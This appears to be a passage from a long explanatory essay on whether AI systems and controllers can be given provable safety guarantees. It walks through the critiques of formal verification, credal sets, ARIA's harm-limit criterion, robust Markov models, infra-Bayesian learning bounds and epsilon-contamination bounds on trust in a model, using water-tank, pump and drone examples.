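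In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, used DNA synthesis to make that argument. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that new molecules would be safe. Hatfield-Dodds argued that such proofs would require simulating a whole human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that closing this gap would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

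Omohundro's narrower proposal, in which the machine makes only sequences from an approved list, avoids the simulation but still faces another of the critic's objections. If a laboratory receives a synthesiser with a flawless proof, somebody has to establish that the machine matches the one in the proof, a check that a proof about prime numbers doesn't require. The machine must have the same wiring, no hidden back door and no manufacturing defect. Checking this could mean taking it apart, and a complete inspection might be impossible in practice. Users of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect it at all.

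Hatfield-Dodds describes four layers with a gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. The gaps matter even inside the computer. A proof about a neural network might treat its numbers as real numbers, but computers round them, so on most machines 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. Hatfield-Dodds thinks conclusions from such a proof would be irrelevant to the actual network. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that world models only move the problem, because developers then have to convince people that the model is accurate instead of that the AI system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

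### From certainty to useful bounds

Moving the problem from the AI system to the equipment can make it smaller. An AI system that controls the tank's valve could open and close it in endlessly many patterns, and nobody could test them all. After the proof, only a few questions about the equipment remain, chiefly whether the pipe and the drain always keep to their limits, which a plumber can investigate. If tests and records justify at most a 1 percent chance that either limit fails in a given year, then the chance of an overflow that year is also at most 1 percent, provided that the rest of the model is right. The 1 percent comes entirely from observation, but without the proof it would bound only the chance of an equipment failure, not the chance that the AI system lets the tank overflow.

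Engineers have long relied on uncertain models with good results. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent a decade. Yet no one has proved that a steel beam obeys the textbook equations. So the argument running from Smith to Hatfield-Dodds does not show that useful bounds are impossible.

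How tight a bound must be depends on the consequences of failure. The 2024 critic accepted rough estimates of failure rates but pointed out that a 1 percent chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee against it. At 1 percent per order, a machine that fills a thousand orders would be expected to make ten dangerous pathogens. Fetzer (1990) made a similar distinction in an online discussion, where formal assessment alone was good enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy. A clever adversary makes failure more likely by searching for the conditions in which the machine departs from the model.

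Fetzer concluded that serious systems need testing, and people who verify software agree. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, what is left to test. The list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it does not cover, running speed, and whether the specified behaviour is what anyone intended. A driver who takes a car round the block can guess how it will climb a hill, but testing software in some cases gives no such assurance about others. Paulson likens software to a car that handles beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Proof is good at finding such rare failures, as long as the model includes the conditions that cause them.

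### Assumptions on paper

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply to any method of making AI safe, because every method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. Someone who infers that an autonomous car is safe because it has driven a million miles without an accident assumes that the next million miles will be similar. They might not be, if other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start to cut in. Threat modelling has the same problem, because a person who never thinks of leaves when building a world model will also omit them from a list of threats.

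This reply is right that testing and expert judgement do not escape the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any means. That is true if "ensure" means "guarantee", but people often gain ordinary confidence in a thing by using it for years without an accurate model of it, as Smith said of most software. Long trial and error is not an option, however, for an AI system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic, just as it was not for the missile defence system.

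The reply is that a written assumption can mislead people more than an unwritten one, because it appears next to a proof. Smith thought that calling such results "correctness" was somewhere between misleading and immoral. Oreskes and colleagues saw the effect in practice with groundwater models. Modellers would tune a model to half of the data, compare it with the other half, find a poor match, tune it again and then describe it as verified. Oreskes and colleagues argued that words like "verified" discourage further scrutiny, and that the people who hear them are often officials with a decision to justify. It seems plausible that a proof inflates people's confidence, but neither they nor Smith measured by how much.

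Explicit assumptions help most when somebody checks them, and their wording matters too. The assumption "The drain removes at least 4 litres a minute" covers blockage by leaves, silt, ice or anything else, including causes the modeller never considered, and a flow meter can test it continuously. The tank proof also assumed that water enters only through the pipe, but nobody wrote that down as a limit to be checked. If the tank has an open top and a cloudburst adds 2 litres a minute, the level can rise by 1 litre a minute while the pipe and the drain both stay within their limits.

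## The view that a model should carry a set of probabilities

An engineer who adds rain to the tank model has to say how likely a cloudburst is, and local weather records may justify a single probability. There are no records for the sale of the factory upstream, so a single probability would be a guess, and a proof would use it as if it had been measured. If the engineer left out probabilities, as the tank proof did with the inflow, the proof would fail because it would have to cover a new owner who floods the pipe every day. Supporters of the third view instead put into the model the set of all probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and accept only conclusions that hold for every member of the set.

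### Credal sets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a climate forecast to explain the motive for using a set of probabilities. Orthodox probability theory requires a person to have an exact degree of belief that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.75 should have a reason for rejecting 0.7497 and 0.75001, but nobody has such a reason.

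The philosopher Isaac Levi used the name "credal set" for a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Mathematicians usually require the set to be closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Convexity is reasonable here because someone who can rule out neither a 1 percent chance nor a 10 percent chance has little reason to rule out a 4 percent chance.

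The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Suppose an engineer can say only that the chance of a leaf blocking the drain this autumn is between 1 and 10 percent. The lower probability of a blockage is then 1 percent and the upper probability is 10 percent. The lower probability that the drain stays clear is 90 percent, which is 100 minus the upper probability of a blockage. The two lower probabilities add up to only 91 percent, whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 100.

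The encyclopedia compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately by the ordinary rule, p(X given E) = p(X and E)/p(E), and any member who gave the evidence a probability of zero drops out. Suppose the tank has an alarm that sounds 90 percent of the time when the drain is blocked and 5 percent of the time when it is clear. If the alarm sounds, the member who started at 1 percent moves to about 15 percent, and the one who started at 10 percent moves to about 67 percent. The range is now wider, although every member thinks a blockage has become more likely. If the alarm stays silent, the range shrinks to between about 0.1 and 1.2 percent. In some problems the range widens whatever the evidence is, an effect called dilation, which a later section examines.

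An interval can arise in two ways. Levi distinguished people who have a precise degree of belief but cannot report it exactly from people whose belief is itself indeterminate, and he thought the second case was the interesting one. The statistician Peter Walley similarly distinguished cases where a correct probability exists but nobody knows it from cases where none exists. Blocked drains have a correct probability, since a water company can count them, but the sale of the factory may not have one.

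Someone with a credal set also needs a rule for acting on it. The usual rule in safety work is to choose the action whose worst expected result, across all members of the set, is best. An example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows how this differs from ordinary expected value. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution justifies both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. The worst-case rule recommends both, because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

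Those choices are weak evidence that people think in credal sets. Some economists suspect that people avoid the uncertain bets because they expect them to be rigged, and several experiments found the pattern less often than textbooks suggest. A stronger argument is that a single distribution can hide how much is known. Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a roulette wheel that may be biased. A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, may give every number about the same chance either after watching a fair wheel for years or without ever having seen the wheel. The prediction for the next spin is the same, though the Bayesian knows far more about the wheel in the first case.

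A Bayesian can answer that a distribution over possible biases records the difference, and Manchingal and Cuzzolin allow that layered Bayesian models can do this. They object that this information is lost when the model averages over the layers to make a prediction. The average is often all a casino needs, but it may not be enough for someone who has to certify that a machine is safe, because it depends on a distribution over biases that may itself be a guess.

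### A harm limit for every model in the class

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built this view into its AI safety programme early on. In April 2024 it invited proposals for the mathematics behind the programme. The call, *Safeguarded AI: TA1.1 Theory*, states that ordinary probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility", and that the programme's descriptions of systems should therefore define classes of probabilistic models. It then gives a criterion of correctness. For every model in the class, the probability that deploying the AI system causes harm must stay below a limit that society sets. If the class is a credal set and the limit is ε, the criterion is

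upper probability of harm ≤ ε.

ARIA's criterion sets a limit but leaves open which of the actions within it to take. An operator could pick the cheapest or the most useful one, whereas the worst-case rule would pick the one with the lowest upper probability of harm.

ARIA wanted one modelling language for systems as different as power lines, epidemics, the movement of goods and delays in business processes. World models in the language should be able to combine probability with nondeterminism, and the call describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for doing so. Both kinds of uncertainty are extreme cases of a credal set, and most real uncertainty falls between them. A set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution. The set of all distributions over inflows between 0 and 3 litres a minute gives no information about which inflow is likely, and the tank proof treated the pipe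 this way.

### Two pumps over 24 hours

Suppose the tank drains through a pump, and the operator must run either pump A or pump B for the next 24 hours. Pump A has a long service record, which puts its hourly chance of failing between 0.001 and 0.003. Pump B is a newer design that may be much better, but with so little data the engineer can say only that its hourly chance of failing is between 0.0001 and 0.0035.

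This is a small interval Markov model. A Markov model describes a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Here the states are "working" and "failed", and a failed pump stays failed. In an interval model, each probability has a lower and an upper limit instead of an exact value. If the hourly chance of failure is p, the pump survives one hour with probability 1 − p and 24 hours with probability (1 − p)²⁴, so it fails within 24 hours with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁴.

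| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly chance of failure | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.0001 to 0.0035 |
| Failure within 24 hours, lowest hourly chance | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Failure within 24 hours, midpoint | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Failure within 24 hours, highest hourly chance | 7.0% | 8.1% |

An operator who plans with the midpoints runs pump B, and one who follows the worst-case rule runs pump A, though both have done the arithmetic correctly. If an operator divides the weight between the pessimistic and optimistic ends, using the same split for both intervals, pump B remains the better choice until the pessimistic end gets about 66 percent. The worst-case rule in effect puts all the weight on the pessimistic end. A later section discusses whether that makes people too cautious.

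Under ARIA's criterion, the answer depends on the limit. If society accepts a 7.5 percent chance of failure in 24 hours, only pump A passes. If the limit is 5 percent, neither pump passes, though both would if judged by their midpoints. The operator then has to fit a backup or collect more data. Another year of records might narrow pump B's interval enough for it to pass, and the operator can use a credal model to calculate how much narrower it has to be. At a limit of 7.5 percent, the upper end would have to fall from 0.0035 to about 0.0032.

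### How a model checker finds the worst case

The pump model has only one interval for each action, so the worst case is obvious. When a model has thousands of states, the worst case has to be searched for by a model checker, a program that computes whether a model meets a specification. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the task as a game in which an agent chooses actions and an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses probabilities from the permitted sets to make the agent do as badly as possible.

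The standard method, robust value iteration, works backwards from the end. Let V₀ be 1 in every safe state and 0 in every unsafe one. With n + 1 steps left, the worst-case chance of staying safe from state s is

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of [ min over permitted P of Σ P(s′) Vₙ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, and an unsafe state keeps the value 0. For the pumps, V₁ is the larger of 0.997 and 0.9965, so the agent picks pump A. The same comparison comes up at every step, and V₂₄ is 0.997²⁴, or about 0.93, which matches the 7.0 percent in the table.

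For interval models, sorting is enough to find the inner minimum, even though infinitely many distributions can satisfy a list of intervals. Suppose the drain is clear now, and the checker has already computed the chance of getting safely through the remaining hours for each condition the tank might be in an hour from now. That chance is 0.99 if the drain is still clear, 0.80 if it is partly blocked, and 0 if the tank has overflowed. The probability intervals for the next hour are 0.85 to 0.97 for clear, 0.02 to 0.10 for partly blocked, and 0.001 to 0.01 for overflowed.

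Nature first gives each condition its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.871, leaving 0.129 to assign. Nature assigns this to the worst conditions first, adding 0.009 to bring overflow to its upper limit of 0.01, then 0.08 to bring partial blockage to 0.10. The remaining 0.04 goes to the clear drain, bringing it to 0.89. The worst-case chance of staying safe is then 0.89 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0, or about 0.961. If the checker sorts the conditions in the opposite order, it gets the best case, about 0.984.

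This shortcut depends on letting nature choose separately for every state and action. Real uncertainties are often linked. If both pumps run on the same unreliable power supply, their failure rates rise and fall together. Ignoring the link is safe, since it only gives nature extra options, but it makes the result more pessimistic. In one example from Suilen and colleagues, a single unknown number affects both of the agent's actions. The agent can secure an expected reward of 75 if nature must fix the number without seeing the action, but only 55 if nature can choose afterwards. Keeping track of arbitrary links makes the computation harder. For a standard kind of objective, evaluating a plan takes polynomial time when the sets are convex and independent, but is NP-hard when they may depend on one another in any way.

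Suilen and colleagues report that, for independent sets and plans that depend only on the current state, the worst-case value is the same whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or can change every hour. A pump with a constant but unknown failure rate is an example of the fixed case, and a pump whose failure rate drifts with the weather is an example of the changing case. An engineer who does not know which case applies can therefore often still calculate the worst-case value. Two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, include algorithms of this type.

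### A drone of uncertain mass

In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) used the method to design controllers for a simulated drone that had to reach a target position within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. They treated wind as random, because weather data can show how often each wind speed occurs. The drone's mass was between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms, but they had no evidence about which values were likelier, so they required the controller to work for every mass in that range.

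They divided the possible combinations of position and speed, which vary continuously, into 480 regions and treated each region as one state. To get an interval for the chance of moving from one region to another, they took 20,000 random samples of the noise and, for each one, drew a box around everywhere the drone could end up with any mass in the range. For that sample, the drone certainly lands in a region if the whole box lies inside it, and may land there if the box only overlaps it. So the share of boxes inside the region gives a lower limit, and the share that touch it gives an upper limit. Each limit needs a margin because the sample is finite. For the upper limit, with 20,000 samples and at most one chance in a thousand of being wrong, the margin is √(ln 1000/40,000), or about 0.013.

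For each starting region, PRISM then found the controller with the best worst-case performance and a lower bound on its chance of success. To test the bounds, Badings and colleagues simulated drones of different masses, using both these controllers and ones built for a mass of exactly 1 kilogram. They called a controller unsafe if it succeeded less often than its lower bound. At the edges of the mass range, 6 percent of the controllers that ignored the uncertainty were unsafe. None of the controllers that allowed for the uncertainty were unsafe, even for masses some way outside the range. The whole computation took about three seconds.

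That is good evidence that a set protects against a parameter error inside the set, but the drone in these tests obeyed the same equations as the drone in the model. The method can also cover some structural errors, if someone can put a limit on their size. In a second experiment, Badings and colleagues controlled the temperature of five rooms with radiators whose power might differ by 10 percent from its nominal value. A joint model of even two rooms exhausted the computer's memory, so they modelled each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as an unknown disturbance, limited by the largest temperature difference that the specification allowed, 5 degrees. The finest version of the model had 82 million transitions and took eight minutes, compared with 52 million and five minutes without the uncertainty about the radiators.

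Newer tools need less knowledge of the equations. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that builds an interval model from a simulator without needing details of its inner workings. The user chooses a confidence level, and the software returns a controller and a lower bound on its chance of success that is correct with at least that confidence. The software also requires a Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly nearby states can move apart. If the bound is 2, two states a millimetre apart can be at most 2 millimetres apart one step later, given the same action and the same noise. Samples alone cannot supply this bound, because the system might do anything between two tested points. The results depend just as much on what the simulator includes. If nobody programmed leaves into it, no number of samples will produce an interval for a blocked drain.

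The size of these models is a more practical limit. If each variable is divided into 100 slices, a system with four variables has 100 million regions, and one with ten has 10²⁰. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) reduced the burden in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* by estimating the probabilities for each variable separately, which is valid if independent noise affects each one. Their method needed up to 23 times less memory and raised the guaranteed chance of success by up to 25 percentage points. The largest system they tested was a robot with four variables, which is far smaller than a power grid.

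### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The drone's designers knew that its mass was somewhere in their range. An AI system that learns from experience needs a similar assumption. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Most of the guarantees for such learners assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the list.

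A simple coin problem shows what can happen when the true process is not among a learner's hypotheses. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, and it considers every bias equally likely at first. After N flips with h heads, Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (h + 1)/(N + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, the prediction converges to it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the prediction converges to one half, which is the best description among the learner's hypotheses but misses the pattern.

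Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. After seven flips there have been five heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of 6/9, or two thirds, just before eight tails in a row. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, and the rule gives 22/33, again two thirds, just before 32 tails in a row. At the end of each block, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't appear in the next block, and that probability stays above one half for roughly the first third of the new block. Since the blocks keep doubling in length, these wrong stretches do too, so more data never fixes the problem.

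A cleverer learner could include the doubling blocks in its list of hypotheses. But supporters of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with credal sets, argue that no list will be long enough for the real world, because a learner cannot represent a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and the world contains the learner itself along with much else. Learning does not always require an exact simulation, though. If two hypotheses disagree on an easy question, one observation can decide between them, even if both are too complex to work out in full. But this helps only if one of the two is right, and nobody knows how to write a short list that includes an exact description of the universe.

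### A bet against a good predictor

Realizability can also fail because somebody is predicting the learner. Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. In each round, a predictor picks one question to ask. The learner may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

A Bayesian who thinks the choice of question has nothing to do with who is right sees an even chance of winning, expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 a round, and so bets. But the predictor knows the answers and how the Bayesian would bet on each question, and asks a question the Bayesian would get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so the true expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of $0.475 a round.

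A player's credal set can include every distribution that makes each answer equally likely, however the answers are linked to the predictor's choice. For any way of betting, some distribution in the set describes a predictor who always picks the worse question, so the worst-case result of betting is −$0.475. Declining gives zero under every distribution in the set, so a player who follows the worst-case rule declines.

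A Bayesian need not lose in this example. One who had considered that the predictor might exploit the bets would also decline, and even a naive one should grow suspicious after losing three quarters of the first hundred rounds. The credal player avoids having to work out in advance how the predictor chooses, but is protected only if the set is wide enough to include predictors that exploit the bets. A credal player who had left them out would also take the bet and lose. And if the predictor actually picks questions by tossing a coin, declining needlessly gives up 5 cents a round.

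Somebody therefore has to decide how wide a set should be. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways of building one from several training datasets, each collected under different conditions. One is to fit a distribution L to each dataset and then include every mixture (1 − ε)L + εQ, where Q may be any distribution. With ε = 0.01, the fitted distribution makes up 99 percent of each mixture. The paper derives limits on how badly a trained model can perform on new data, provided that the distribution behind the new data lies in the set. That is a weaker assumption than having the exact distribution on a list, but no amount of old data can prove it.

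### What infra-Bayesianism adds

An agent that uses credal sets still needs a way to learn which set is correct. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem. In the basic version, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every way the agent might behave. The agent can assign ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses, but it assigns none to the members of a set and instead assumes the worst case among them.

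A set of probabilities lets a hypothesis be true without being complete. Suppose a device shows heads on every even-numbered flip and follows a rule on the odd-numbered flips that is too complex for the agent. Every hypothesis that predicts all the flips is then either false or too complex. "Even flips are heads, and odd flips may be anything" is both true and simple, and an agent with that hypothesis can bet on the even flips and decline the rest. The hypothesis resembles a sound abstraction, because it allows everything the device does and much that it never does. The agent still needs the right partial hypothesis on its list, but partial hypotheses are much easier to find than complete ones.

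In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) studied a simple kind of repeated choice to show that agents can learn in this way from a reasonable amount of data. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent picks an option ("arm") in each round, sees an outcome and receives a reward. In the version with credal sets, each arm has a fixed set of distributions that the agent does not know. Nature can draw each outcome from any distribution in the arm's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

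The natural standard of success is how well the agent could have done if it had known the sets from the start. Let V* be the reward per round that the best arm guarantees on average, whatever nature does within its set. The regret after N rounds is

N × V* − the agent's expected total reward when nature does its worst.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that still fit the evidence and picks the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward. It plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out a good part of the list, and then repeats the process. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do within it. Kosoy proves that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

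R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C.

D_Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, D_W is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis places on the average outcome, and C is the range of possible rewards. R measures the size of the hypotheses. S is at most 1 and is smaller when the credal sets meet the edge of the outcome space at a shallower angle. The limit on total regret grows with √N, so the limit on average regret per round shrinks with 1/√N, and a hundred times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth.

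The proof needs four assumptions. Each credal set must consist of all distributions whose average outcome is permitted. The permitted averages must be defined by linear equations, not inequalities. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too abruptly. The hypotheses must fit into a finite-dimensional space in which their conditions vary linearly. The bound then holds for every hypothesis in the class, so the agent needs no prior probabilities, but the true hypothesis must be in the class.

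The second assumption excludes the two pumps, at least if the only outcome is whether a pump fails, because "between 0.001 and 0.003" is an inequality. With only two possible outcomes, the theorem allows either an exact failure rate or no information about the rate. Kosoy adopted the restriction because it made the proof much easier, and notes that simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. So the theorem doesn't show that the sets engineers use most often are easy to learn.

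One example that qualifies is a patient with three symptoms, A, B and C, whose doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs every month. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses and one unknown number for the patient. The chance of symptom C depends on the doses, which of the other two symptoms are present, and four more unknown numbers. Nobody understands symptom B, so the doctor assumes the worst about it. Kosoy calculates that S = 1, R is at most 12, D_Z = 10 and D_W = 5.

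With those figures, the number in front of √N is about 4,600. If the monthly reward can vary by at most 2 units, the regret can never exceed 2N, so the theorem adds no information until 4,600 × √N is smaller than 2N. That takes more than five million months, even without the factors that the formula leaves out. The algorithm may do far better than its guarantee, and Kosoy expects that others can tighten the bound. The result helps describe how regret grows in the long run, but a doctor could not use it to guarantee anything about a patient's treatment.

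Kosoy is similarly modest in *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a post about the work, describing it as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs hopeless amounts of data, and reporting that infra-Bayesian learning passed. No version of the algorithm with an efficient running time exists, which Kosoy thinks is probably because nobody has got around to finding one. A bandit also has no state that carries over between rounds, unlike a tank, whose water level at one o'clock depends on its level at noon.

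Appel and Kosoy removed some of these limits in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their theory allows any convex set of distributions, so it can express inequalities. It also covers systems that change from state to state, if there are few enough states to list in a table. They characterise which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows at most as a power of the number of rounds, with an exponent below one. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, however, and they do not address running time. Their guarantee still requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to allow what nature actually does. If every hypothesis about the tank assumes a clear drain, the guarantee no longer holds once the leaf blocks it.

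## The view that a stated limit on trust in the model is enough

Supporters of the fourth view keep a single model without adding the leaf to it, carry out the proof in that model, and state an upper limit, ε, on the chance that the model is wrong. This is called a bounded-confidence model, a name also used for an unrelated model of how opinions spread. The leaf, the storm sewer and anything else the modeller missed count towards ε, so the engineer needs to know only how large ε should be.

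### One in a billion becomes one in a thousand

Let p be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the model is right. Harm can happen when the model is right and when it is wrong, so

P(harm) = P(harm if right) × P(right) + P(harm if wrong) × P(wrong).

The first factor is at most p. The proof doesn't cover the case where the model is wrong, so the cautious value for the chance of harm there is 1. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε, then

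P(harm) ≤ (1 − ε)p + ε.

Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, and engineers trust the model at 99.9 percent. The overall chance of harm is then bounded by 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001, or about one in a thousand. A better proof would barely change this bound, because even a proof that harm is impossible in the model leaves the 0.001 term.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived this bound for safety engineers. They considered an expert who will say only that a system's chance of failure is below y, with confidence 1 − x. Many probability distributions fit that statement. The worst one assigns probability 1 − x to a failure chance of exactly y and probability x to certain failure, so the overall chance of failure is (1 − x)y + x. An engineer who believes that a shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, and must show that it fails at most once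 in 1,000, therefore needs to be about 99.91 percent sure.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same reasoning to global catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They suppose that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance, which brings the total to just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and a thousandth of what the total would be if a flawed argument meant that catastrophe was certain. Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean that the report understated the risk than overstated it, because when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher.

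The chance of harm if the model is wrong is therefore worth reducing. Strigini (2025) explains why regulators like to see a "backup claim", such as evidence that the chance of an accident is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim of 10⁻⁷ is mistaken. With ε at 0.001, the bound becomes 0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2 in 10 million, compared with about one in a thousand without the backup claim.

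The backup has to hold in the situations where the main model fails. An overflow pipe on the tank is a poor backup if the same leaves can block it. According to Ord and colleagues, the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had a better backup. Physicists first argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. Their second argument, which doesn't depend on the theory of evaporation, was that if stable black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

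### The same bound as a credal set

The previous section described the ε-contamination model, a credal set of mixtures (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where P₀ is one fitted distribution and Q may be any distribution. The probability of harm is highest when Q makes harm certain. *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2021) gives the upper probability of any event A that is not impossible as (1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε. When A is harm and P₀(A) = p, this is the bound above, so the fourth view is mathematically a special case of the third. It is attractive because an engineer has to justify one number instead of an interval for every transition in the model.

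Adding the same ε to every action never changes which action looks safest, because the action with the lowest p also has the lowest bound. In the two-pump example, the midpoints gave a 4.7 percent chance of failure for the well-tested pump A and 4.2 percent for the newer pump B. With any shared ε, pump B still looks safer, although much less is known about it. To reverse the order, the engineer has to give pump B an ε at least about half a percentage point larger than pump A's.

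In an ε-contamination model with a shared ε, every possible event also has an upper probability of at least ε. If society's limit on harm is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, no action meets the limit, not even closing the inlet and walking away. Ord and colleagues considered a similar worry, that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. They answered that nobody knows of any way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This answer works only if one compares the risks of acting and not acting, instead of holding each to a fixed limit.

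### A million steps

A controller that runs for a long time gives its model many chances to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this in a footnote. Suppose that a proof shows a system to be safe in the model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The chance that the model holds for the first step is at least 1 − ε. If it has held so far, the chance that it holds for the next step is again at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these together, the system is safe for all n steps with probability at least

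(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is about 0.37 after a million steps. A controller that makes one decision a second takes a million steps in less than twelve days. Keeping the figure at 0.99 for a year would require an ε of about 3 in 10 billion per step.

The 37 percent is a guaranteed minimum, and the true chance of safety may be much higher, because a step where the model is wrong need not cause harm. The formula also works better for errors that can arise at any time. A leaf can arrive in any hour, so its risk accumulates, and counting it only once at the start would make the bound too optimistic. Whether the pipe and the drain share a storm sewer is fixed from the first step, so an engineer can cover a mistake about it with a single ε for the whole period. Counting that mistake as a new risk every second would make the bound far too pessimistic.

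### Where the number comes from

An engineer could start from how often similar arguments turn out to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers that estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of seriously flawed papers is probably higher.

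They also examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The case put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation had around 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would make ε about 0.3 percent, over a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a real flaw. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but experts had still missed a gap in an argument on which a great deal depended.

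Another source is expert judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it would fail less than once in a hundred demands. Yet the average failure rate implied by their answers was about one in a hundred, because the remaining 10 percent of their belief covered much higher rates. So a person can be 90 percent sure that a failure rate is below a limit and still have beliefs that imply an average rate close to that limit.

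Testing seems more objective. If each trial fails with probability q, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that q is below 3/n. The table shows how many failure-free hours different claims require.

| Claimed limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
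|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report that the most frequently quoted target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. The target is reasonable because even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have roughly a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they conclude that nobody could show that complex software met it.

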